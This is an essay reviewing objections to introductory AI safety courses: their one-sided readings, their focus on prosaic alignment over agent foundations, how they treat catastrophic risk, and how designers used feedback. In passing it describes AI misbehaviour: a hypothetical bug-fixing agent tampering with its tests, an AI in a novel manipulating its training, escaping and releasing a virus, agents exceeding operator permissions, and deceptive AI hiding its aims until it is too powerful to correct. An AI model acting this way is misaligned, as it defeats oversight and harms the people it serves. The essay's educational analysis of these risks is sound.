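Optional reading is also a poor place for an objection. Jones found that few of the optional resources on BlueDot's 2024 alignment course had more than 20 readers, and inferred that BlueDot should spend most of its effort on the core resources. If an objection appears only in the optional reading, most students won't see it, even though the course designers can truthfully say they included it.

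Sometimes a single word can present a contested premise as settled. A Finnish data scientist who took the Cambridge course pointed out that the curriculum described an AI as learning to "deceive" the people rating its behaviour. She thought it was more accurate to say that the people had rated it badly. Ngo accepted the point and changed the text to say that the AI had learned behaviour that misled its evaluator, adding that deliberate deception was probably beyond the systems of the time. Without that change, students might have taken an ordinary training error as proof of the disputed claim that AIs learn to deceive.

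### Votes and discussion prompts

BlueDot's voting exercises ask students to take sides, and some of the statements in the 2024 session plan, such as the one about good AIs protecting us from bad ones, are common objections to the argument for catastrophe. But the exercises are at most a partial remedy, because students saw each of these objections only as a single sentence, with no reading that defended it.

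That may be one reason for the excessive agreement that Jones reported, though many participants may also have agreed with each other before they applied. When the Finnish data scientist asked people around her what they had read before they became convinced, the most common answer was roughly that they had always known AI risk was important.

Agreement in a meeting may also hide private doubts. She noticed that she had begun to speak in discussions as an "AI safety compatible" version of herself, who was at ease with the jargon and talked about AI safety as something "we" should work on. After her group's meetings she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. Other participants may not have felt this way, but if even a few did, an open vote would exaggerate how much the group agreed. A facilitator could check by holding an anonymous vote before the discussion.

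Jones also reported that asking participants how they could improve a proposed safety technique seemed more productive than asking only why it might fail or whether it would be useful. This makes sense as teaching advice, because beginners can list flaws in a technique without understanding it but have to know how it works to improve it.

The advice works less well for the premises. Someone who asks how to improve a method for detecting deceptive AI has already assumed that deceptive AI is worth detecting. If designers used only prompts of this kind, discussions would probably be livelier and more skilled, but nobody would be prompted to question the problem itself. Jones based his view on the quality of discussion and didn't measure whether students became better at judging the arguments. A course could use critical questions about the premises at the start and constructive ones once it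 reaches techniques.

Princeton POLARIS Lab's *COS 598A* is a graduate-style alternative in which students hold debates based on the readings and can suggest their own readings. The suggested texts for a week on making models robust include one paper that proposes a defence and another in which defences fail over longer conversations. Debating requires students to present a case properly, which is harder than voting against it. An introductory course could hold a similar debate on instrumental convergence, with Bostrom on one side and Gallow on the other.

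Course designers' most direct reply to the objection is that students are free to disagree. BlueDot Impact promises participants in its *AI Alignment Course* "space to engage with, evaluate and debate these ideas". Ngo's sceptical prompts show that the early course was also meant to allow debate. But beginners who have read only one side have to come up with the other side's arguments themselves, and those arguments will usually be weaker than a professional philosopher's.

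### The dispute over critical readings

Course designers can also reply that good critical texts are hard to find. Ngo said this about goal-directedness, and the question came up again when Eleni Angelou presented a new university course in *I designed an AI safety course for a philosophy department*. She taught the course, which required no prior knowledge of AI, at Queens College in New York in autumn 2023. She combined philosophy, AI safety and the social study of science and technology, partly to avoid copying AI Safety Fundamentals.

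One reader asked how far the course would acknowledge that some people vigorously disagreed, and wrote that nearly all the required reading came from the perspective of effective altruism and LessWrong. This was a slight exaggeration, since Angelou had also assigned work on the social risks of language models and on responsibility for technology. But in the week on instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis, students read a defence of each, the first by Bostrom and the second by another author.

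The reader mostly expected to agree with Angelou, and proposed the useful standard that students should be able to tell apart what almost nobody disputes, what the teacher firmly believes but colleagues might find crazy, and what is only the teacher's best guess. A teacher can meet this standard without giving both sides equal time.

In the discussion that followed, someone suggested adding articles by Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who dismisses fears of AI takeover. Others thought such criticism too weak to deserve much space. One commenter cited the scientist Michael Nielsen, who had looked for a work arguing that AI's risks are ordinary and manageable in as much depth as the best work arguing that they are extraordinary, and was surprised not to find one. Nielsen did find three short pieces stimulating. One was by LeCun and a co-author, and the commenter noted that the other two,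 by Katja Grace and David Krueger, were by people in AI safety playing devil's advocate.

The scarcity was partly due to where people looked. When Angelou shared the same syllabus on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader recommended Thorstad's paper for the week on the singularity. Bareis and colleagues also found few critics in their databases, but thought critics "seem to publish elsewhere". Nielsen pointed out that "the sky is not falling" is not an obvious subject for a serious book. If he is right, the shortage of long sceptical works is stronger evidence about what authors like to write than about whether the sceptics are wrong.

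People who accept an argument may also be poor judges of its critics. LeCun's defenders in the discussion said he was influential and represented a real body of opinion, but they didn't claim that his arguments were good. His influence is a reason to assign him if the aim is to teach students what informed people believe. If the aim is to teach them which beliefs hold up, a critic who grants more of the argument would be a better choice. One commenter thought the best objection would be that the world doesn't offer enough leverage for even a superintelligence to become much more powerful than people.

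The claim of scarcity was more reasonable in 2021 than it is now. Gallow, Belrose and Pope published their objections in 2024, and Harvard's course has used Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AI is a normal technology. Open Casebook's *Threat 1*, part of a collection of teaching materials on AI regulation, lists Grace's counter-arguments among its recommended readings. *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* describes a programme on existential risks in general, with a week on alternative frameworks that includes the paper "Democratising Risk".

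Angelou was still teaching the course in 2025, and the description in *Phil 122, Queens College, City University of New York, Spring 2025* (Angelou, 2025) says that students will examine the "possibility and likelihood of an intelligence explosion". A teacher can present the other premises the same way, by asking how likely each one is and assigning a reading by someone who thinks it is not very likely.

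## The objection that the courses equate alignment with work on today's machine learning

The technical courses mostly teach prosaic alignment, which is research on understanding and improving systems like the ones companies already sell. Researchers who favour theory object that newcomers come away thinking this is the only kind of alignment research.

The mildest version of this objection is that the syllabus leaves out a branch of the field. Some critics go further and think that a course that covers only methods researchers already know how to work on hides the question of whether those methods could ever solve the main problem.

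### What a prosaic course teaches

In a later version of its alignment course, BlueDot Impact gave every unit a guiding question. For the unit on human feedback, it was "Why do AI systems today mostly do what we want?" In the next two units, students considered how to scale that feedback for more powerful models and how to stop AI systems from gaming it. The unit on interpretability covered what goes on inside a model.

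In rough outline, developers who train a model on human feedback first have people compare pairs of its answers. They then train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. This rewards whatever people approve of, including answers that mislead them. In his late-2022 notes, Ngo pointed out a trade-off between this method and training a system simply to copy people. A system that copies people has the least incentive to misbehave, but it is hard to get it to do better than people. Human feedback can reward a good solution nobody expected, but it can also reward manipulation.

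One method of scalable oversight splits a long task into parts that people can check. In a 2021 project that became core reading on the 2022 course, researchers trained a model to summarise whole novels by summarising short sections and then summarising the summaries. A person could judge each step without reading the book. In another method, called debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend.

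Anyone who spends most of a course on these methods is assuming that advanced AI will resemble today's large neural networks, which developers train on data and feedback. They are also assuming that methods that help with today's systems will still help with much more capable ones. The methods could fail on more capable systems even if those systems do resemble today's.

### Two questions about one system

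Suppose a company trains an AI agent to fix software bugs and rewards it when its code passes a set of tests. A prosaic alignment researcher might ask whether having a second AI model review the agent's changes makes the agent less likely to tamper with the tests. The researcher could train one version with the reviewer and one without, then count how often each tampers with the tests.

Someone who works on agent foundations might ask whether the network contains anything that counts as an agent, and how we could tell. *My research agenda in agent foundations* includes this question about machine learning systems in general, and suggests that an answer could help with safety evaluations. If the bug-fixer is only a bundle of habits, a reviewer that breaks the habit of tampering may be all the company needs. If it contains something that searches for ways to make the tests pass, the reviewer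 is one more obstacle for it to get around. Counting how often the bug-fixer cheats may not distinguish these cases, because it could stop tampering in both.

The prosaic researcher could have a result within weeks, but the theorist first needs a definition of an agent that applies to billions of numbers in a network, and researchers haven't agreed on one. The same agenda describes confusion as normal in this work because researchers don't yet understand the basic objects they study. The Alignment Forum's page on *Agent foundations* lists other puzzles, such as how a mind can reason about a world too large for it to consider in full, or reason well before it has worked out everything its beliefs imply. Researchers disagree about whether they have to solve such puzzles before anyone can align a powerful AI.

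### How agent foundations left the syllabus

In late 2022, Ngo assigned everyone on the course a little reading on agent foundations. It consisted of an introduction to agents that are part of the world they reason about, plus one of three short pieces on more specific work. One of the three covered logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. He warned participants that people disagreed about how relevant agent foundations was to systems based on deep learning. He also asked them to name historical cases in which a new mathematical formalism had cleared up scientists' confusion, and to say whether those cases were grounds for optimism about agent foundations.

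The 2023 course moved the subject into a week that groups could choose instead of governance. Students in groups that chose it had more than three times as much reading on the subject as before, and the rest had none. BlueDot Impact expanded the unit partly by adding a piece on cooperation and conflict that Ngo had put under governance the year before. People who wanted more theory could go on to Alignment 201, Ngo's more advanced curriculum, where BlueDot Impact lists agent foundations as a separate track.

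By March 2024, BlueDot Impact's plans for the alignment course included no session on agent foundations. Groups no longer had a choice, and everyone studied technical approaches to governance.

| Version | Place of agent foundations | Core reading (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Part of week 7, for everyone | 25 to 30 |
| 2023 | A full week, as an alternative to governance | 100 |
| Alignment 201 | One track in week 7 | 170 |
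| March 2024 | No session | 0 |

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to Bernardi's account of the course, was tempted to fill the gap with a separate course on conceptual alignment. In a footnote, though, the commenter granted that removing agent foundations was quite reasonable, because shorter timelines made it less pressing and most beginners would not gain much from a week on it so early. The commenter added that many of them might wonder why they were being taught it.

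The point about beginners is convincing. Some participants had only just learned what a neural network was, so a week on logical induction and decision theory would probably have taught them little.

The point about timelines is less convincing. It makes sense if theory takes decades and the prosaic methods are likely to be good enough, or at least to help in the time available. But if those methods would fail on AGI, its early arrival makes the lack of theory a bigger problem, even if researchers have less hope of developing it in time. AI systems have also begun to solve famous open problems in mathematics, so theoretical work may go faster than people expected when BlueDot dropped the week. It is hard to guess how much faster, because researchers in agent foundations still have to decide which definitions are worth proving theorems about.

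### Jones's list of omissions

In December 2024, Jones published a post on BlueDot Impact's blog listing seven areas that its October 2024 course left out. BlueDot Impact has a nearly identical list for the June course.

The list includes agent foundations, shard theory and developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's structure changes during training. Shard theory explains a trained system's behaviour by many "shards", each of which influences decisions in certain contexts, rather than by one specified goal. Jones compares this to a person who sometimes stops work to eat when hungry, because stopping for lunch has gone well before.

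The other four areas are safety when many AI systems interact, deliberately creating misaligned models to study them, technical work on moral philosophy, and alternative training methods such as imitating people.

The list only partly supports the theorists' complaint. Agent foundations and technical moral philosophy are largely theoretical, but developmental interpretability and research on deliberately misaligned models use present-day networks, so BlueDot was leaving out prosaic research too. Some of the omitted areas are also small. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work full-time on that subject. An eight-week course can't give a session to every area of that size.

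Later changes to the curriculum are better evidence for the theorists. Jones had explained that research on deliberately misaligned models was a way to study deception. According to one participant's summary, BlueDot Impact's 2025 technical course covered deception and scheming as a main area of study. Agent foundations did not return. Limited space explains why BlueDot had to leave subjects out, but not why it brought back deception rather than agent foundations. The most likely reason is that researchers had meanwhile produced striking experiments on deception, which are much easier to teach than an unfinished theory.

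Jones did not equate alignment with machine learning. He told students in his post that it was unclear whether developers would keep building AI with technology similar to today's, and that the field had no agreed definition of alignment. He called agent foundations "in some ways" the basic science of alignment, but gave the subject only two paragraphs.

### Whether the methods address the hard part

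The more serious objection would still stand if BlueDot brought the week back. Its best-known advocates are theorists writing about the field. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge" (2022) that most researchers' plans did not engage with the central difficulty. He expected it to appear when an AI's abilities began to extend to new areas much faster than its good behaviour did. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, argued in "The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem" (2024) that researchers drift towards problems on which they can make visible progress. He compared the field to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

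Both criticised what researchers choose to work on, not introductory courses. Their criticism would apply to a course only if its designers taught the methods without asking whether those methods would work on AGI.

In his 2022 notes on scalable oversight, Ngo did distinguish between techniques with more evidence behind them on existing problems, such as human feedback, and techniques with better reasons to think they might work on AGI, such as debate. He added that no technique yet had both advantages. He also assigned a core reading on the problems found in experiments with human debaters. In response to one discussion prompt, participants could consider whether it was reasonable that most of the readings so far assumed deep learning, and how far a change of paradigm would undermine them. Participants who wanted a project in agent foundations could work through a set of mathematical exercises.

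In Alignment 201, Ngo told readers not to assume that researchers agreed on how useful any research direction was. He advised them to form their own views on whether each technique might scale to AGI.

The 2024 course did less to equate alignment with work on today's machine learning. One of the six statements in its voting exercise was that transformative AI would be similar to existing technology, so students had to notice that assumption, at least briefly. But Jones prefers asking how to improve a technique, while the theorists most want students to ask why it might be insufficient for safety. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that a facilitator on the next course doubted that the techniques help people address the fundamental problems.

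Later students did learn about flaws in particular methods. The participant's summary of the 2025 course mentions the limits of training and the inadequacy of current benchmarks. This weakens the charge that the courses hide the problem, but doesn't fully answer it. A student who learns that human feedback has flaws, then that debate has flaws, will probably conclude that both need more work. Soares and Wentworth want students to consider instead that researchers could fix every one of these flaws and still have no solution.

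Prosaic alignment researchers know about this difficulty. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) describes it as a central challenge to find concrete work that can be done now, because AI will already have transformed the world by the time the research matters. A course could assign that passage alongside any of the methods it teaches.

### The reply from the ML Safety Course

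Some course designers deny that there is a single hard part for a course to miss. The ML Safety Course, which Dan Hendrycks created at the Center for AI Safety, is more closely tied to ordinary machine learning than Ngo's curriculum was. Students learn to make models robust, monitor them, align them, and improve the institutions and defences around them. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* defines alignment as reducing the hazards that result when models pursue the wrong goals. In one assignment, students look for Trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model.

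In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an oil and gas engineer liked the course's systematic approach but thought it mainly bought time for people to solve "the hard problem". Thomas Woodside, who helped create parts of the course, replied that its makers disagreed with this framing and saw many hard problems, which researchers need to work on iteratively.

The engineer also doubted that rotating pictures to improve an image classifier would help anyone align AGI. Woodside agreed, but thought researchers could learn from such techniques what robustness requires in general. The engineer did not see what Trojans had to do with an AI that conceals its aims. Woodside answered that a Trojan makes a model do a specific thing in a specific situation, which is perhaps similar to an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to turn on people. Learning to find Trojans might therefore help researchers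 detect that kind of AI.

These are sensible reasons to do the research, and engineers in other industries make things safer by adding one imperfect barrier after another. But iteration only works if people survive their failures and learn from them. The engineer noted that one side of a standard diagram of industrial accidents shows recovery measures, and that this side would be empty for an existential catastrophe.

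The disagreement therefore depends on what the early failures will be like. If they are small and resemble the later, more dangerous ones, researchers can fix them one at a time and Woodside is right. If AI systems instead behave well until they are too powerful to correct, experience with earlier systems may not prepare anyone for the most important failure. Students could discuss this question without any background in mathematics, and they would learn more from it than from voting on whether a "hard problem" exists.

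The ML Safety Course gave them little help with this. The engineer found it unclear how many of the techniques would scale. In the discussion of the review, another reader pointed out that the course's makers had assessed how each problem related to AGI failures, but in a separate series of posts. This reader thought that emphasizing such links heavily might deter students interested only in the technical content.

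### Courses for more theoretical newcomers

Another response is to teach the conceptual questions in a different course. PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from fields such as biology and philosophy into AI safety, ran a reading course in 2023 called "Key Phenomena in AI Risk". Participants studied how AI systems could come to pursue dangerous ends, and could think about goals and selection without first learning how to train a language model. The organisers tried not to commit them to any particular approach.

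The forum commenter considered this the closest existing course to the one they had in mind, which would have been more technical and less introductory. Their course would have met twice a week, once to discuss the readings and once for participants to try out their own ideas. The commenter wanted participants who already knew the basic arguments, and suggested debates on whether counting arguments are valid and whether human feedback has solved part of the problem by default. Bernardi liked the idea and advised asking three to five experts what they considered most important in agent foundations before writing a syllabus.

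A separate course suits people who already suspect they would like theory, but it doesn't help a talented mathematician who takes an ordinary alignment course, concludes that the field consists of training language models, and leaves. Course designers could reach that person by assigning half an hour of reading on one theoretical question, about as much as Ngo assigned in 2022.

### How the prosaic assumption looks in 2026

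The decision to frame the readings in deep learning is much harder to dispute in late 2026 than it was in 2022, when Ngo asked whether it was reasonable. The most capable AI systems are still built around large language models, and developers still train them partly on feedback. A student who learned about human feedback and interpretability in 2022 learned things that apply to the systems people now use, and the course designers deserve credit for that choice.

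The courses' focus on today's machine learning could still prove mistaken if the first system to match people at everything works quite differently. AI now does a growing share of AI research, and it might find such a design. A long run of similar systems is only moderate evidence that this one will be similar too.

The success of language models is weaker evidence about whether the methods will carry over. Human feedback makes today's models mostly do what people want, but several agents exceeded their operators' permissions this year, so the methods are imperfect even on the systems researchers designed them for. People can also still check much of what these systems produce. A computer can verify a proof that no human would have found, but not that a thousand-page plan for reforming a health service contains nothing its readers would object to if they understood it. Scalable oversight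 is meant to work in cases like the plan, where its failures would also be hardest to notice.

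## The objection that the courses say too little about catastrophe

Some critics want introductory courses to be more alarming. They think advanced AI could well kill everyone, and that too many students finish a course without understanding why. AI ethicists make roughly the opposite complaint, that the courses say too little about present harms.

Critics who make this objection claim both that the courses leave students unable to explain the argument for catastrophe and that the argument is correct. The first claim may be true even if the second is false.

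### BlueDot's June 2024 course

The facilitator who doubted that BlueDot's techniques reach the fundamental problems was commenting on the alignment course that ran from June to October 2024. Jones recorded this doubt without replying to it. Jones also reported that other facilitators thought the course might not be clear enough about its focus on catastrophic and existential risks. BlueDot agreed and mainly blamed session 2, "What is AI alignment?", the only session whose resources averaged a rating of 4 or lower. Jones thought the session's learning objectives were unclear too. BlueDot had improved the session a little since March and planned bigger changes for October.

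BlueDot wanted participants to leave with motivation, skills and context, meaning knowledge. They did very well on context, and most of those BlueDot interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques. Jones rated the course "okay, but not excellent" on motivation. Participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should want to work on. BlueDot had tried to correct this by shaping their projects, but that wasn't enough.

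Many of these students apparently knew the methods better than the reasons for them. The feedback on AI control may be another sign. Control shared a session with two other topics and seemed less relevant, so BlueDot considered dropping it. But planning for a model that works against its developers will seem irrelevant to anyone who doesn't take that possibility seriously. There are also more ordinary explanations, since Jones thought good resources on control were scarce and later sessions did not build on it. Control is now a regular part of BlueDot's technical course.

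Outside critics say the courses pass on a movement's priorities, and they could read the same review as confirming this. BlueDot counted a failure to grasp catastrophic risk as a failure of motivation, although understanding an argument would normally count as knowledge. A student may understand the case for catastrophe and still doubt it. If the organisers count that student as insufficiently motivated, they are treating disagreement as a defect for the next version of the course to fix.

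"Grasp" may only have meant "understand", though. Someone who leaves an alignment course thinking it was about making chatbots more polite has misunderstood it, and the organisers should want to know. Jones did not separate students like this from those who understood the argument but doubted it, and he described his assessment as subjective. A course could separate the two groups by asking students to state the argument for catastrophe and then to say whether they believe it.

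### Lens Academy's case for depth

Lens Academy, a free non-profit platform that Luc Brinkman founded, makes a similar complaint about AI safety courses in general. It thinks that most of them cover the field broadly without going deep on the parts that matter most, and that students finish having heard the ideas but often can't explain why alignment is hard or think strategically about what to work on. Lens names no particular course and gives no figures. Jones's review partly supports the complaint, but only for one course.

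The complaint fits some courses better than others. In early 2023, about 40% of the alignment course's reading was on why AGI might be dangerous. BlueDot's current technical course, by contrast, spends most of its time on methods and relies on students having taken AGI Strategy first.

Lens concentrates on misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost everything and pursues goals people did not intend. It also tries to measure understanding, while most courses check only whether students have done the reading. After a student reads a passage, an AI tutor asks for an explanation in the student's own words and helps improve it. Students then meet for weekly group discussions. Lens first tried this with 20 students over seven weeks and prepared a larger trial for April 2026.

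Lens has no application process and hopes to bring the cost of each additional student below $10. The organisers of the 2022 alignment course spent £440 per student. The two figures aren't comparable, because one is a target for each extra student and the other is an actual average, but the target does show that Lens wants to reach a lot of people.

### A course built on one book

Lens chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the main text for its newer introductory course, Superintelligence 101. In the book, Nate Soares and MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that all humans will die if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques anything like today's. Ngo's early readings supported only the much weaker conclusion that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

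The course takes about five hours a week for six weeks. According to *Learn about the risks of superintelligence*, which advertised the June 2026 round, the course also covers intelligence explosions, governance and ways to contribute.

Lens Academy made the choice partly out of necessity. In *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies*, which announced the course, the organisers say they had struggled to find easy-to-understand texts for most of what they wanted to teach, and that the best introductions were often chapters of the book.

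Lens had also noticed that newcomers seemed to value the book more than people already in AI safety did. Lens thinks this is because Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it for a general audience. The book makes a series of claims that would together establish its conclusion if true, and it uses parables and analogies to make them intuitive. Lens admits that the book doesn't explain the arguments and evidence behind those claims in depth. People already in AI safety get little from the parables because they already know MIRI's position, and they also know that most of the field doesn't share it.

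This is plausible, but insiders may also be less impressed because they know the objections. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, discusses the book's story about Sable in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Sable is an AI that manipulates its own training, escapes, and creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power. Barak finds another story, *AI 2027*, much more realistic because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability. In that story, each AI system helps to build and align a slightly more capable successor, until a badly misaligned one deceives its developers. Someone new to the subject might find Sable gripping and not notice the jump.

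If newcomers are persuaded partly because they can't see which evidence is missing, their enthusiasm says little about how good the argument is.

Some commenters objected to the contrast. One was an insider who liked the book, and the person who replied conceded that it would have been more accurate to say that insiders who think doom unlikely don't become much more worried after reading it. Another, who seems to have helped with the announcement, regretted the word "newbies". This commenter had completed BlueDot's technical curriculum in both 2023 and 2024 and still found that the book clarified several important intuitions. This is only one person's experience, but Lens says broad courses leave this kind of gap.

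### Whether one book deepens or narrows

*Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant's review of the course, found that using a single book gave the course structure, though the participant had feared it would feel restrictive. Each discussion built on earlier chapters, and the group talked better because everyone had read the same thing.

After each reading, participants wrote down everything they could remember before looking back at the text. They then noted what had confused them, which claims they doubted and what assumptions they had noticed. After that, they answered questions that asked them to explain or evaluate the reasoning.

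Students who reconstruct the book's argument every week will probably know it far better than students who skim four articles. They are also regularly asked to doubt it, which doesn't happen in many courses. But they have to think of the objections themselves, as Ngo's students did in 2022, and the text they now read defends an even stronger conclusion. The exercise therefore doesn't teach them how contested the argument is.

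Brinkman replied to the review that the book "isn't perfect" but makes a relatively compelling introductory case for the risk of AI takeover. He expected to add other resources, especially on the AI safety community and on what participants could do next. But students would learn more about the argument from a critic than from these, and Barak's few paragraphs on Sable would take five minutes to read.

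Lens has offered little evidence so far. One of its course creators ran a trial book club and saw "remarkable subjective success". Several applicants to AI Safety Quest, which offers calls to people who want to get involved, mentioned the book. Neither observation compares the book with another text, and people who apply for a call after reading it are among those it impressed. In the comments that Lens quoted, earlier learners praise the breakout sessions, the mixture of opinions and the people they met. The reviewer believed that AI safety was important before joining, so the review can't show that the course persuades anyone.

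It is also unclear what would count as success. Lens says it measures understanding, but it explained its choice of book by stressing how well the book convinces newcomers to worry. It hopes the book will convince enough readers for people to act together and pause the development of superintelligence worldwide. A student who can explain every step but remains unconvinced would meet only the first standard. Lens already has tests with marking criteria, so it could give the same test to its own students and to those of a broader course, and report separately how worried each group was.

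### The fear of promoting AGI

Anyone who wants courses to focus on superintelligence has to address an older worry from the same side, that the Cambridge course would inspire more people to build AGI than to make it safe. Describing AGI as powerful enough to kill everyone also makes it sound powerful enough to be worth building.

Bernardi thought ChatGPT had made this objection less pressing, and he is right that a course can no longer do much to spread the idea. But his reply applies only to the years after 2022, and the first online cohorts met in 2021.

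A course can also speed up AI development by giving people skills and contacts, and the release of ChatGPT did not reduce that risk. BlueDot suggests safety teams at AI companies as a place to work, and a critic may think this work helps the company more than it helps safety. Even experienced people are unsure whether their own careers have such effects. Brinkman reports that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sees a 49% chance that his own actions are making things worse. Lens has since created a course on strategy, *Forecasting, Modeling, and Shaping AI Futures*, partly for people who work full-time in AI safety and aren't sure whether they are reducing the risk of AI takeover. Lens recommends that newcomers take the course before they specialise.

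Testing this fear would require knowing how many former students now work on making AI more capable, and how many of them would have done so without taking a course. BlueDot counted the members of its 2022 cohort who went into AI safety.

### Harvard's course and self-improving AI

A more recent worry is about who teaches the courses. Barak, who teaches Harvard's graduate AI safety course *CS 2881R* (2025), also works part-time at OpenAI. The course is more demanding than the free ones, and applicants had to reproduce a research result to get in, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* by Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant. About 70 of the 274 students who had expressed interest took the first round in autumn 2025.

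A commenter on Rinberg's post was glad the course existed but saw a risk in its closeness to OpenAI, which has said it wants to develop AI capable of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines this as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says the company has not achieved it yet. The commenter compared the danger to that of building mirror life, synthetic bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones, and feared that courses like Harvard's would neglect this danger in favour of immediate harms that might embarrass AI companies.

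The syllabus shows that Harvard did cover the subject. In October 2025 the class had a whole lecture on recursive self-improvement. The assigned readings covered how quickly AI progress might accelerate and what kinds of intelligence explosion are possible, and the further readings included a case against the singularity. In September 2026 the next class had a session on self-improvement and the future course of AI. One of the two guests was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, and his inclusion suggests that the course was not trying to hide the danger.

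However, the commenter was partly saying that companies perhaps shouldn't pursue recursive self-improvement at all, and the 2025 readings are mostly about how fast it would go. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) treats it as an open question whether to start. He notes that companies are beginning to pursue self-improvement while many of the people involved express concern, and he argues that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes.

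Barak has written about the danger himself. He imagines AI development as a continuous process and thinks the level of misalignment is very unlikely to stay exactly constant. If it rose by 10% with each generation of AI, it would be nearly seven times as high after twenty generations, while a 10% fall each time would reduce it to about an eighth. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, and sees this as a matter of execution and investment more than new discoveries. He adds that if it grows, "we could end up in a bad place".

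He acknowledges the risk but treats it as something to manage while the work goes on. Students could learn a lot about self-improvement from him and still hear less about the case for refusing to start it.

The guest list is better evidence for the commenter. The 2025 syllabus names ten guest lecturers, of whom four came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, one from Google DeepMind and two from independent safety organisations. Barak acknowledges in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that people from OpenAI were easier for him to get, though he was trying to find a variety of speakers. One reader was surprised, because other AI safety programmes had attracted interesting speakers from across the field.

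Barak also put a conflict-of-interest notice in the syllabus and invited students to raise any concerns with Harvard's administration. Students can allow for a bias more easily if they know about it and get a chance to argue. Among the 21 of 69 students who answered a survey, there was a fairly strong wish for more time to question the guests and more encouragement to challenge contested claims.

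Someone who replied to the commenter did not mind the connection with OpenAI, as long as the instructor made clear that many reasonable people consider the companies' conduct highly irresponsible. This person was more concerned that computer science departments seldom hire the people most worried about AI. Those people therefore rarely get to design a university course, and usually appear in one only if somebody like Barak invites them.

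## What course designers changed and why

BlueDot has rewritten its courses often since 2022. Some of the changes look like responses to critics, but the designers may have made them for other reasons, so it helps to compare each change with the reason they gave. It also helps to ask whether BlueDot's way of collecting feedback would have picked up the critics' objections.

### How BlueDot collects criticism

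Participants in BlueDot's 2024 alignment course could rate each reading out of five and add a comment. They also wrote feedback at the end of each meeting. After the course, BlueDot sent a survey to everyone it had accepted, including people who had dropped out early. Staff also interviewed participants, took reports from facilitators, and reviewed recordings of the groups that tried each session first.

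The readings and videos received very good ratings in March 2024. Jones reports an average of 4.27 across 8,400 ratings. Even the two least popular items, an article on the chip maker Nvidia and an introduction to interpretability, averaged 3.7.

In the survey, complaints about technical faults, such as a website that lost people's answers to exercises, came up in 16% of responses, and requests for more technical content came up in 6%. The other complaints, each in at most 3% of responses, were about the project sessions, the workload, poor attendance by other participants, slow shared documents, rushed discussions, a change of group halfway through, and the emphasis on careers. None of the themes Jones listed concerned effective altruism, AI ethics or disputed premises.

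The survey is weak evidence that the critics' objections don't trouble people who take the course, mainly because people put off by the course page never received it. BlueDot Impact also selected among applicants. When it advertised the early 2023 round, it was "most excited about" applicants well placed to do technical alignment research, though it expected a quarter to a half of participants to have other backgrounds.

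Jones also left out the rarer complaints, only noting that there were some, and he does not give the number of responses. If 200 people replied, 1% would be two people, so one participant's complaint about the absence of AI ethics would not appear in the list, even if it ran to a page.

BlueDot's other methods have similar gaps. Participants can only rate assigned readings, so the ratings don't show which subjects are missing. The weekly feedback is more open, but in the BlueDot Impact session plans, participants type it next to their names in a document that the whole group can see. This works for reporting that a discussion felt rushed, but less well for someone who has started to doubt that AI will seek power and suspects that nobody else in the group shares that doubt.

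One participant expressed a doubt of this kind, giving an article a very low rating and commenting, "This just wasn't super convincing?" Jones noted that many others had found the article convincing. He listed the comment among low ratings that were mostly hard to act on, understandably, because the participant didn't say what was wrong with the argument, though an interviewer could have asked.

BlueDot acted quickly on complaints about how it ran the course. Only 2% of responses objected to the new groups for the project phase, but facilitators objected too, and BlueDot stopped reshuffling people. It refused to reduce the emphasis on careers, which 1% of responses criticised, because careers are part of its mission. The percentages are too close to explain why BlueDot acted on one complaint and not the other. It was willing to change its methods but not its purpose, which several of the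 critics' objections are about.

Feedback from participants can push a course further in the direction it already leans. BlueDot responded to the 6% who wanted more technical content by adding optional technical exercises to three sessions, including the one on interpretability. These participants had applied to a technical course, so they naturally wanted more technical content. Theorists who think newcomers already see too much of today's machine learning would have disliked the change.

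### The changes and their stated reasons

The table pairs seven changes with the objections they bear on. "Not on record" means the designers published no reason for the change, though they may still have had the objection in mind.

| Change | Date | Objection it bears on | Did the designers give that objection as their reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from EA Cambridge | 2022 | Effective altruism's priorities | No. They wanted to focus solely on the courses. |
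| New name, from AGI to AI Safety Fundamentals | Between early 2023 and March 2024 | Missing AI ethics and present harms | Not on record |
| Loss of the agent foundations week | By March 2024 | Alignment equated with machine learning (the change made this worse) | Not on record |
| Rewriting of session 2 | 2024, with the larger changes planned for October | Too little about catastrophe | Mostly yes. Facilitators thought the focus on catastrophe was unclear, and the session had low ratings. |
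| Proposal for modular courses | September 2024 | Missing present harms | No. They wanted shorter waits, shorter courses and less repetition. |
| AGI Strategy course | Announced in 2025 | Too little about catastrophe | Not in those terms. They thought the old courses were not comprehensive enough for the pace of AI progress. |
| Frontier AI Governance course | Announced in 2025, revised in September 2026 | Contested premises taught as settled | No for the new course, which had the same reason as AGI Strategy. Not on record for the 2026 exercises. |

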